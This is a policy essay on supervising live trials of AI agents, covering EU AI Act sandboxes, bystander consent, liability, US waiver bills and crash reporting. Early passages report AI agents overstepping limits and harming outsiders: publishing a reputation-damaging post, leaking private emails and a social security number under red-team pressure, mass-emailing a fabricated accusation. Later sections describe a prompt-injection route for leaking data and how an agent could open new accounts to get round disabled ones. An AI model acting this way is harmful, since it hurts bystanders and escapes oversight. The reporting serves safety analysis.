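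In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The uncertainty matters for judging how the agent behaves, but much less for judging the set-up, because in all three cases nothing prevented the operator's machine from being used to publish a post that could damage Shambaugh's reputation.

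Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied such failures on purpose. They ran six agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, a chat server and broad control of their own computers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them. Several of the resulting cases affected people who took no part in the conversation:

- A researcher with no authority over one agent claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails from it, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
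- Another agent refused to give out a social security number from its (fictional) owner's mail. Asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details.
- An agent published a document that named six researchers without their consent.
- After the two weeks, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and reported a made-up threat from a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account was suspended for unrelated reasons.

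The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and one declined to post a fake system notice that carried hidden instructions for other agents.

The study can't show how often agents fail, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure that, but a single example proves that a failure is possible. The researchers also let untrusted people talk to the agents directly, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. A company with a stricter set-up should do better against attackers in a chat channel, but it would have more trouble with email, since anyone can write to an email address.

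They attribute the failures to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a reliable representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is dealing with and who else its actions affect. The agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". A bystander who is only described in a message isn't speaking, so their interests are the easiest to neglect.

### Whose consent the AI Act requires

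Article 60 of the AI Act, on real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, relies heavily on consent. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, each subject must agree freely before taking part. Beforehand, the provider must explain clearly:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- its conditions, including how long the person will take part;
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason;
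- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's registration number and whom to contact.

The provider must document each subject's consent and give them a copy. Subjects who withdraw can have their personal data deleted. Law enforcement tests don't require consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects.

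The Act defines a subject as a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions. A company or charity therefore cannot be a subject, so Heifer International would have had no say under these rules. The Act is less clear on whether a person who receives an agent's email "participates".

There is a good argument for reading "subject" broadly. A job applicant whose CV a test system ranks is surely a subject, although the recruiter is the one using the system, so participation must include people a system is used on. The preamble also justifies the guarantees by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*), and that phrase is not limited to users.

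A recruiter knows who the applicants are and can ask them in advance, while an assistant's future correspondents are unknown. Even a message asking for their consent would be unsolicited contact. If the consent requirement is read broadly, nobody could lawfully test a high-risk agent that writes to strangers. The narrow reading covers only users and people whose cases the system handles. It is more workable, but it gives other bystanders no right to consent. This is a practical case of van de Poel's objection to consent.

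Bystanders have some protection under either reading. The Act's outright bans stay in force during a test, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* sets out. These bans cover, for example, manipulative AI that causes significant harm to the person it manipulates or to somebody else.

Inside a sandbox, the authority has more discretion. Article 76(2), as adopted in 2024, requires it to verify that a live test meets the conditions of Article 60 but lets it set aside two of them, the time limit on the test and the duty to protect subjects who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The authority can't waive consent under this provision.

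The power to extend a trial is sensible, because some effects take more than a year to show. The power to waive the protection of vulnerable subjects is harder to defend. The Act requires only that they be "appropriately protected", which already lets the safeguards be adapted to each test, so it is hard to think of a good trial that would need the waiver.

The invented assistant is not a high-risk system, so its safeguards would come from the terms the authority and the company agree on under Article 58(4). Those terms must protect fundamental rights, health and safety, and they are not limited to the people who enrolled, so the authority could use them to protect bystanders.

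EU data-protection law also applies to the volunteers' correspondents. A volunteer can let the company process her own data but can't consent on behalf of a sister who emails her. The company needs another legal basis for reading the sister's emails. The sandbox authority must also involve the data-protection authority.

### Who pays when an outsider is harmed

When bystanders can't be asked beforehand, the law relies mostly on compensating them afterwards. In California, a self-driving car manufacturer must be able to pay five million dollars in damages, which it can cover with insurance, a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't) or its own money. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes compensation easier to get once self-driving cars are in ordinary use. The insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at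 fault, such as the manufacturer.

Fintech sandboxes focus on protecting customers. Arizona makes participants tell customers that the firm is not immune from civil liability for losses its product causes. Wyoming requires a bond of at least $10,000, in proportion to the product's risk, as security for consumers' losses. If a product on trial fails to deliver a customer's rent, the landlord has to rely on ordinary contract and payment law.

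Participants in an EU AI sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties, even when their good-faith compliance protects them from fines. Some legal scholars object that this may discourage developers from joining, and suggest insurance as a remedy. Insurance would also help victims, because the AI Act does not require providers to prove that they can pay damages. A start-up with little money could lose a lawsuit and be unable to compensate the person it harmed.

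A bystander who sues may also find it difficult to win. Under most national laws, they must show that the provider was careless, and a provider that followed a plan its regulator had agreed to has a strong defence. If that defence succeeded, the bystander would bear the cost of the accident.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not require proof of carelessness, and it covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But under the AI Act, a lawful sandbox test does not count as placing a system on the market, so a company could argue that the directive does not apply. The directive mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not have helped Shambaugh, whose reputation suffered most and who also did not know whom to sue.

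Compensation also works badly for small losses. If 100,000 outsiders each lose two minutes to an unnecessary message, together they lose more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. No recipient would claim for two minutes, so an insurer would pay nothing and the company would have no financial reason to send fewer messages. Preventing this kind of harm requires limiting the assistant's reach in advance.

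### Limiting reach, and the cost in realism

There are four main ways to limit an agent's reach. Each makes the trial less like ordinary use.

| Limit | What can still affect outsiders | What the trial can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated websites and mailboxes | Nothing, if the isolation holds | Reactions that the designers did not foresee |
| Read-only access | Visits to websites, use of private information in the mail, some data leaks | What happens after a message goes out |
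| Approved recipients | Messages to people who agreed, and copies they forward | How unsuspecting people react |
| Human approval of outgoing actions | Whatever the reviewer lets through | What the agent would do alone |

Simulation protects outsiders best, but the people who build a simulated recipient also decide how it reacts. The AI Village team did not expect its thank-you emails to cause such anger, so if it had built a simulated Rob Pike, the simulation would probably have responded favorably.

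Read-only access uses real information, so it better tests whether the assistant understands a messy mailbox. It is not completely safe, because requesting a web page also sends information. A malicious email could instruct the assistant to open a web address containing the volunteer's private details, and the site's owner would receive them. Limiting the assistant to a list of permitted sites would mostly prevent this, but the trial would then involve much less of the open web.

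If the assistant can write only to approved recipients, real people read and answer its messages. A dental practice could agree to take part, for example, and software could block mail to any other address. But that practice would probably be more patient than most, and its staff would know that some messages came from a trial, so the results would make the assistant look less irritating than it is.

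Requiring human approval for outgoing messages keeps the recipients realistic but makes the agent less independent. Willison (2026) argues for it after another live experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to fix its own mistaken orders and wasted police time with a poor diagram. The AI Village has since adopted a version of it. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents must submit the recipient and text of a proposed message, and the organisers approve it only if it offers substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the rule because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents can reply without approval to people who wrote to them first.

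Who approves the messages matters a great deal. The AI Village's organisers consider the recipient's interests, whereas a volunteer who wants an earlier appointment will mostly consider her own. Company staff would be more neutral but expensive. If each of the 2,000 assistants sent ten messages a week and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take about 167 hours a week, or roughly four full-time employees. A company could afford that for a trial but not for a product with 100 million users, so the trial would test a safeguard that the released product would lack.

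The AI Village's rule is also only an instruction to the agents. Disabling their email accounts would not have been enough, because an agent with an unrestricted browser could register for a free account elsewhere. Willison realised this after first thinking that the organisers should have disabled the accounts. A limit on reach therefore has to cover every route out of the system, and software that the model can't override has to enforce it. The invented assistant can't submit web forms, so it can't open a new account that way.

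A sensible order is to test first in simulations, then with recipients who have agreed to take part, and then with strangers, with a person approving each message to them. The company can compare complaint rates between stages. A jump when strangers start to receive messages would show how much the willing recipients had made the results look better.

In the invented trial, the assistant may write only to addresses that the volunteer has already exchanged mail with or typed in personally. Each of the 2,000 assistants may contact at most 20 different outsiders during the 26 weeks, so the trial can reach no more than 40,000. Software at the mail server enforces both limits. Every message carries a notice that an AI system sent it as part of a trial, with a link that stops all further messages to that address from every assistant in the trial. The company may not use outsiders' emails to train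 its models. It has five million euros of insurance and pays outsiders for proven losses without requiring them to show that it was careless.

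## Which laws are relaxed, and for what

Insurance and a cap on contacts give outsiders some protection, but most of the protection for both outsiders and volunteers comes from ordinary law, such as privacy rules, consumer rules, and licensing rules for doctors and financial advisers. A regulator can grant a trial participant an exemption from some of these rules while the trial lasts, either by waiving them or by agreeing not to enforce them.

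Waiving a rule and declining to enforce it have different consequences for everyone else. If a regulator waives a rule, the company no longer has the duty, so a customer can't complain that the company broke it. If a regulator only promises not to punish breaches, a company that breaks the rule is still breaking the law. A victim may be able to rely on the breach in court, and officials can often still order the company to put things right. Both approaches are called "relaxed rules", so a scheme that forgives fines sounds as permissive as one that suspends safety standards.

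### The tools in use

The FCA uses three main tools in its sandbox. The first, restricted authorisation, is an ordinary licence limited to the test. It relaxes rather little, because the firm must still qualify for the small business it plans to run. The FCA can also waive or modify its own rules for a firm if following them would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve their purpose, and if the change does not harm the regulator's objectives. It cannot waive an Act of Parliament this way. If neither tool fits, the FCA can write a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test, provided the firm deals with it openly, keeps to the agreed limits and treats customers fairly. The letter binds only the FCA, so customers keep their claims against the firm.

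In the Digital Securities Sandbox, relief goes deeper, because Parliament gave the Treasury power to switch off or modify legislation itself for participants.

US vehicle exemptions waive actual legal duties, but only if the manufacturer meets Congress's test. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel can ask NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, to exempt it from particular safety standards. On one of the four statutory grounds, it must show that the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as an ordinary one. A rule about the driver's mirrors protects nobody in a car that has no driver, so the agency can waive it without reducing safety. Recall law and every standard the exemption does not name still apply, as they do to Zoox under its current exemption.

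Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs regulatory mitigation agreements, which were created by a 2024 state law. An agreement can give a company time to correct a breach before any penalty, or lower the fines. It must also state limits on the trial, including the number and types of users. The prescribing pilots got their relief from licensing rules through the same office.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, provides for an AI sandbox. The Texas Department of Information Resources runs the programme, and a company also needs approval from any agency whose rules are involved. An approved company may test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licence or registration it would otherwise need, and the attorney general may not take action against it for breaking a waived rule. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such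 as systems intended to incite self-harm, and the programme cannot waive those bans.

The UK government proposed the AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and asked for evidence on how to run it. Under the proposal, companies in fields such as health care, transport and professional services could test AI products while officials modified specific legal requirements, and a modification that worked could become permanent. The government ruled out changes in areas including consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. It left open whether a central body or the individual regulators should run the scheme.

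| Scheme | What it relaxes | Who grants it | How long | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | FCA rules, or their enforcement | The FCA | The length of the test | Acts of Parliament; customers' claims |
| US vehicle exemption | Named federal safety standards | NHTSA | Two years on most grounds, renewable | Recall law; all other standards |
| EU AI sandbox | Fines; limits on re-using personal data for some projects | The supervising authority | Set to suit the project, extendable | Bans; liability; nearly all duties |
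| Utah agreements | State rules named in the agreement, or the penalties | The AI policy office | 12 months, extendable once, under the 2024 law | Federal law; all other state law |
| Texas AI sandbox | Licensing and other state rules | The Department of Information Resources and the agency concerned | Up to 36 months | The state's AI bans; federal law |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Specific legal requirements | Undecided | Time-limited | The areas listed as untouchable |
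| US SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal agency rules and guidance | The agencies, with an appeal to a White House office | Two years, renewable up to ten | Statutes; consumers' claims for actual damages |

In most of these schemes, the body that enforces a rule also grants relief from it, or at least has to agree to the relief. The UK proposal leaves this undecided, and the US bill does not require it on appeal.

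### In the EU, less punishment but most of the duties

Article 57(12) of the AI Act contains the main relief that an EU sandbox offers. It protects participants from administrative fines for infringing the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable to third parties.

Under the Act, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for using a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Protection from these fines is valuable, but the authority can still order a participant to change or stop what it is doing.

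For a system like the email assistant, which is not high-risk, the protection from fines matters less than those numbers suggest. A lawful sandbox test does not count as placing the assistant on the market, so most of the duties that could lead to a fine do not yet apply. The company therefore gets more relief from this rule than from Article 57(12).

Data-protection law is a greater worry for the company because the assistant reads whole mailboxes, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) carries fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Article 57(12) covers other laws too, but only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying. Following the AI authority's advice therefore does not protect the company from GDPR fines unless the data-protection authority also took part and gave guidance.

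The sandbox rules do not suspend the Act's bans. In July 2026, legislators added a ban on AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images, if their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. This matters for tests of general-purpose image generators, because a volunteer might well ask for such an image.

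Article 59 is the one place where the sandbox rules relax a duty rather than a penalty. EU data-protection law generally stops a company from collecting personal data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. Inside a sandbox, a participant may re-use lawfully collected data to develop, train and test an AI system, if the project meets a long list of conditions, including these:

- The system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area: public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services.
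- The participant needs the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data would not do.
- The data stay in a separate, protected computing environment that only authorised people can enter.
- The processing does not lead to any decision or measure affecting the people the data describe.
- The participant deletes the data when its participation ends or the retention period runs out.
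- The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

A hospital group could use Article 59 to train a cancer-detection system on old scans, but a company could not use it to test an assistant on live mailboxes. Managing appointments is not on the list of public interests, the system is not high-risk, and the assistant's purpose is to act on the information it reads. Article 59 suits isolated development before real users are involved, and is of almost no use in a live trial.

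A company could delete every record on time, as required, and still hold a model from which some of them can be extracted, because a language model can memorise passages of its training text. The conditions are much clearer about the records than about the model.

### What changed in 2026

The July amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mostly changed who runs the sandboxes and when, and did not change Articles 57(12) and 59. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than before. A sandbox plan must also incorporate any plan for testing in real-world conditions, so a participant negotiates a single document. The amendments clarify the role of data-protection authorities in supervision, which should make the protection from GDPR fines easier to obtain. However, that protection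 depends on an authority's guidance, and an authority could attend meetings without giving it.

The new Article 57(3a) allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to set up a sandbox for the systems it supervises. These are mainly AI systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group. A major model developer's chatbot would normally be eligible, while a start-up's assistant running on a licensed model would remain with a national authority.

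The AI Office "may" establish this sandbox, whereas member states must establish theirs. If it never does, a company that makes both the model and the assistant may have no sandbox to apply to, because the amendments preserve the states' power to run sandboxes for systems they supervise, and they do not supervise these. However, according to the preamble to the Commission's implementing regulation, any provider within the Act's scope should be able to apply to a sandbox. A preamble helps to interpret a law but creates no right, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it. This uncertainty affects the general-purpose systems for which supervised trials would be most informative.

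The amendments also require the AI Office to give smaller firms priority. This will probably have little effect, because few small firms train their own general-purpose models.

That implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026, sets the working rules for every AI sandbox in the EU. Its preamble is reproduced in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a page on the Norwegian EU-law tracker Europalov. Under the preamble, small firms take part free of charge unless exceptional costs arise, while authorities may charge larger firms the cost of the service. Authorities across the EU should use common criteria and templates, and rejected applicants can appeal. None of this relaxes any substantive rule, and the preamble adds that testing inside a sandbox does not affect other EU and national law on real-world testing.

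On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced that they had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the Council noted that temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements can apply inside a sandbox. It wants member states to set clear conditions for taking part, including on participants' liability. It expects authorities to agree on how to divide responsibility for sandboxes that cross a border.

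The Council recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes would not be binding. The Commission proposed it in September for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to its press release in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026), so it leaves the AI Act's own sandboxes unchanged. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That may be true in practice for a general-purpose assistant, because its users run into national law that the AI Act does not mention, such as the rules on who may give legal advice. A member state could use the Council's principles to build a sandbox for those rules, but it could not use the sandbox to waive EU law unless that law allows it.

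### Why one exemption leads to another

A payment app falls mainly under one regulator, which knows why it wrote its rules and can decide which to relax. A general-purpose assistant can fall under several sets of rules in one morning without any change to the product. If a volunteer asks it whether to stop taking a tablet, medical-device law may apply. If the volunteer then asks whether to move a pension, financial-advice rules may apply, and if they have the assistant write to 30 former customers, privacy and marketing rules may apply.

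A company that wanted relief from all of these would need to ask each authority separately, and under Article 57(12) each authority would also have to supervise and advise. A trial that touches four fields of law in three countries could involve twelve authorities, which is hardly practical for a small firm running a 26-week test.

The company can go without relief and restrict the assistant so that it complies with every applicable rule, which means testing a narrower product. Alternatively, a government can give one central body the power to relax many kinds of rules at once. This power explains much of the appeal of the AI Growth Lab and of the federal sandbox proposed in the United States. Their main weakness is that a central body understands each rule less well than the regulator that wrote it.

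Exemptions also multiply because one model can underlie many products. Suppose ten start-ups build ten assistants on the same licensed model, and each joins a sandbox with a cap of 2,000 people. Each regulator would count 2,000 people exposed, but 20,000 would be exposed to any flaw in the model itself. The model's developer might not take part in any of the ten trials, yet could change all of them with a single update.

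Exempting an entire general-purpose model from a law would avoid a separate negotiation for each product, but it would also cover uses that no regulator had examined. A regulator might reasonably relax a privacy rule for a hospital's letter-drafting tool because staff read every letter, but that reason wouldn't apply to a dating app that uses the same model. An exemption is therefore safer when it is limited to a specific product, task and set of safeguards. Utah's agreement with Nolla does this by granting relief only for what the company proposed.

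The same reasoning suggests that there is a good case for a waiver when a rule would prevent the trial and another measure can protect people equally well during the trial. Vehicle exemptions come close to this standard because they require equal overall safety. If a rule is only expensive to follow, waiving it makes the trial cheaper but less informative, because the company will have tested a product that it could not lawfully sell afterwards.

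### Whom to admit, and with what

In *Sandbox Boundaries* (2020), the American law professor Hilary Allen considered who and what a fintech sandbox should let in. This question matters more as exemptions grow, because participants receive relief that their competitors do not, and choosing participants in effect means choosing who has to obey which rules.

The EU's new criteria for selecting AI sandbox projects partly show what the sandboxes are for. According to Europalov's copy of the preamble, authorities should consider what regulatory or practical difficulty a project raises, how much officials would learn from it, how far it serves the public interest, and how innovative the system is. They may also consider how mature the proposal is and how many projects they can handle.

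Innovation is a poor filter for general-purpose AI because almost any product would pass. The preamble treats an existing technology applied to a new field as potentially novel, and users can apply a general-purpose system to new fields at any time. The criterion about legal difficulty is much more useful, because applicants must identify a legal question that the trial could help to answer. Finding out whether an assistant becomes a medical device if it reminds people about tablets is a reason to run a supervised trial, but reaching customers sooner is not.

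Sandboxes usually favour small firms, which can least afford lawyers. With general-purpose AI, a small firm's product may run on a model licensed from a very large one. If the small firm's trial goes well, the model's developer can cite the result to every other customer, even though it never applied to the sandbox or accepted any conditions. An authority could require the developer to sign the sandbox plan too, and at least promise not to change the model without notice.

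Admission criteria cannot prevent a sandbox from favouring its participants, but a regulator can limit the advantage by offering the same terms to any company with the same kind of product and by publishing the guidance it gives.

### The SANDBOX Act

The broadest exemption power on offer is in the SANDBOX Act, a US bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced on 10 September 2025. Its full name is the Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation Act. It had not become law when the policy database AGORA copied the text in February 2026, and it was still attracting criticism that September.

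According to the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the programme. The process has these steps:

1. A company names each federal rule it wants waived or modified, explains why the benefits outweigh the risks, and describes how it will reduce them.
2. Within 14 days, the OSTP director sends the application to every agency with jurisdiction.
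3. Each agency has 90 days to approve or deny the part that concerns it, and can ask for 30 more. If it does not answer, the director presumes that it has no objection.
4. A company that an agency has turned down can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to decide whether the appeal sufficiently addresses the agency's concerns. If it does, the director grants the waiver.
5. The waiver takes effect once the company signs an agreement with the director and the agency that sets out how it will reduce the risks.

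A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it four times, for ten years in all. The director must renew it unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has not corrected a breach of its agreement.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents Cruz's bill as a way for developers to test and launch technology without being held back by "outdated or inflexible federal rules", with safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*, Cruz said the wider framework would "cut through bureaucratic red tape".

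The text supports part of this. Many federal rules assume a human driver, clinician or adviser, and some serve no purpose when there isn't one. The bill also deals with the twelve-authority problem, at least within the federal government, because a company files one application, the director finds the agencies, and each agency has a deadline. No other scheme described here does this as simply. The bill would also hold participants to some obligations, such as reporting any harmful incident within 72 hours and publicly telling consumers that the product is being tested.

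The claim about safeguards is weaker, because the bill defines the risks narrowly. Agencies weigh the benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. A health and safety risk is one "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on health. Read literally, that excludes an error that kills one user in 10,000, because it is unlikely to kill any given user, even though it would kill 10,000 people among 100 million. Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so a loan wrongly refused by a biased system does not count. Leaked private messages do not fit either definition, though an agency might call the leak an unfair practice.

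The bill also contains no exposure cap. It allows companies to offer products "on a limited basis" without defining the phrase, and it mentions the number of consumers only as something to report afterwards. An agency could ask for a cap in the agreement but is not required to. Vehicle safety standards are agency rules, so a robotaxi maker could arguably use the bill to get around the statutory limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

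The most prominent recent attack on the SANDBOX Act comes from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner argue that the bill creates "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, had made a similar charge soon after the bill appeared, writing in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that it would let an obscure White House office hand out "nearly limitless exemptions" to individual businesses.

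The critics are mostly right that the bill is broad. It covers any federal agency's rules, guidance, bulletins and published answers to frequently asked questions. A product qualifies if it uses AI "in whole or in part", as much ordinary business software now does. Lawfare gives credit decisions as an example of what the bill could affect.

The bill's one real limit is that it waives rules but not statutes. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices, for example, is in a statute and would remain. But the bill expressly includes rules that a statute requires an agency to write, and those often contain most of the protection. Congress passed the main US law on health records in 1996, but the detailed duties of hospitals and insurers are in the health department's privacy rule. Waiving that rule would leave the statute in force but with little content.

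The bill's appeal process can fairly be called unprecedented, because it lets an official with no responsibility for a rule overrule the agency that enforces it. Waivers are not new, since agencies already waive their own rules, as NHTSA does for vehicles. Treating an authority's silence as consent is not new either, since the EU does so after 30 days for real-world tests of high-risk systems. But the EU's tacit approval starts a test in which all the safeguards apply, whereas the bill's helps to remove a rule.

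A stranger provision in the bill supports the critics better than the appeal does. The OSTP director can apply for a waiver on his own initiative if he thinks it would advance the development or use of AI in the country. If an agency denies the application, the director writes a statement answering its objections, and the bill names no one else to judge that answer. Once he has obtained the waiver, any company may apply to use it. The programme then becomes a way to suspend a rule for a whole industry rather than a test of individual products.

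The bill also provides a way for suspended rules to be repealed. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress would consider it under accelerated procedures. In the same message, the director would have to explain why each waived rule should be amended or repealed. The bill extends this requirement, perhaps by mistake, to rules that an agency refused to waive, so the director would have to argue for changing a rule even if no trial had shown that people were safe without it.

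The bill does place some limits on deregulation, despite the accusation that it has none. Permanent repeal would need a vote in both houses of Congress. Consumers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order, though the bill does not mention the fixed sums that some consumer laws award without proof of loss. It is also unclear how useful the right to sue would be if the waived rule contained the duty that the company breached. Goodwin's complaint about transparency is partly right. The director must publish the assessment criteria for comment and give Congress all the application materials each year, but the public would not normally see a company's application before an agency decided on it.

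The length of the waivers is the easiest point to settle. An opponents' letter published by WGA, the screenwriters' union, objects that ten years is far longer than a pilot could need, and the FCA and Arizona allow much shorter trials. After ten years, a product has customers who rely on it and competitors who have copied it, so it is no longer a trial. Limiting waivers to two years with one renewal, requiring a cap on users and giving the agencies the final say would remove most of what critics object to while keeping the bill's best idea, the single application.

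In the invented trial, the company licenses its model from another developer, so it applies to a national sandbox rather than the AI Office. The regulator waives no duties, and the company's only relief is protection from fines under the AI Act and the GDPR. The GDPR protection applies because the data-protection authority joins the supervision and advises on reading outsiders' emails. Neither the medical-device regulator nor the financial regulator takes part, so the company must comply fully with both sets of rules, and it instructs the assistant not to recommend changes to medicines or investments. The model's developer signs the plan and agrees to give two weeks' notice of any update.

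## Watching the trial and stopping it

Stopping a trial requires a signal that something is going wrong, a person who receives it and has authority to act, a threshold for acting, and a working switch. The regulator and the company should agree on the threshold before the trial starts, because a team with money at stake can nearly always find a reason to wait another week. The company behind the email assistant can suspend all 2,000 accounts at once, but an emergency stop can itself hurt someone, as happened in San Francisco in 2023.

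### Crash reports

Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered named makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes. The current version of the order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the automation was running at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting someone outside a car, such as a cyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and most lesser crashes go into a monthly report.

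Companies have little discretion over what counts as a crash. A crash is any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, whether or not the software was at fault. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if nobody has checked the facts. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

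Until 2025 the deadline for reporting serious crashes was one day. NHTSA lengthened it to reduce paperwork, and kept the new version unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra burden on companies. This is a loss for trials, since near misses are more common than crashes and would give an earlier warning. Consumer Reports has criticised another gap: driver-assistance crashes no longer have to be reported just because a car needed towing.

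The order sets no threshold for taking cars off the road. Reports help NHTSA decide whether to investigate, and it can then seek a recall. In California, the DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk.

### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

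The car's software had not detected that she was there. It tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which suited most collisions but was dangerous in this one.

People at Cruise learned about the dragging within hours. The timeline below comes mainly from an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator.

| October 2023 | Inside Cruise | What regulators received |
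|---|---|---|
| 2nd, late evening | A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and took photographs | Nothing yet |
| 3rd, 3:45 a.m. | An engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath | Nothing yet |
| 3rd, daytime | More than 100 employees knew | Meetings with the DMV and NHTSA; for NHTSA, also the full video and a written report that left out the dragging |
| 11th | No correction | A second written report to NHTSA, again without the dragging |
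| 13th | Staff showed the DMV a new video without the clearest camera angles | The full video, after the DMV insisted |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about the meeting on 3 October. The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees said they had played the full 45-second video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played it or tried to, but that a poor internet connection may have hidden the crucial part. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The employees had assumed that officials would see it and ask, and they were focused on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

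Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. In a comment, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also notes that the published findings leave out GM's internal discussions. But even in the version most favorable to Cruise, officials depended on a video call to learn that a car had dragged a woman along the street.

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately and with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to an earlier stage of testing. To get the permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause, show how it had tested and validated its changes, and say why it had not shared complete data at first.

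The DMV got the full video eleven days after the crash and acted eleven days after that. The evidence of a problem was very clear, and the legal power to stop the trial worked as soon as the DMV used it. The weak point was communication between the company and the regulator.

The penalties came much later. In September 2024, Cruise agreed in NHTSA's *Consent Order* to pay $1.5 million for filing incomplete reports. That November it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The consent order also required Cruise to report its safety measurements every 90 days, including any level at which it would cut back its driving. A regulator could ask for such a threshold before a trial instead of after an accident.

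### Payment trials and the AI Act

Many problems in a fintech trial show up on their own, because accounts have to balance and customers notice missing money. Under the Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2016 guidelines, a firm reports its progress on an agreed schedule. The authority can end the trial if the firm breaks a condition, or if a flaw is too dangerous and the firm can't fix it in time. Arizona requires a firm whose product fails during the test to notify the attorney general and report what it did to protect customers. Thresholds are often sums of money, so software can block a payment that would cross one, stopping part of the trial before anyone has read a report.

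Article 60 of the AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The provider must report any serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone died. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider must reduce the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test, and it needs a procedure for recalling the system promptly. The authority can inspect without warning and can also suspend the test.

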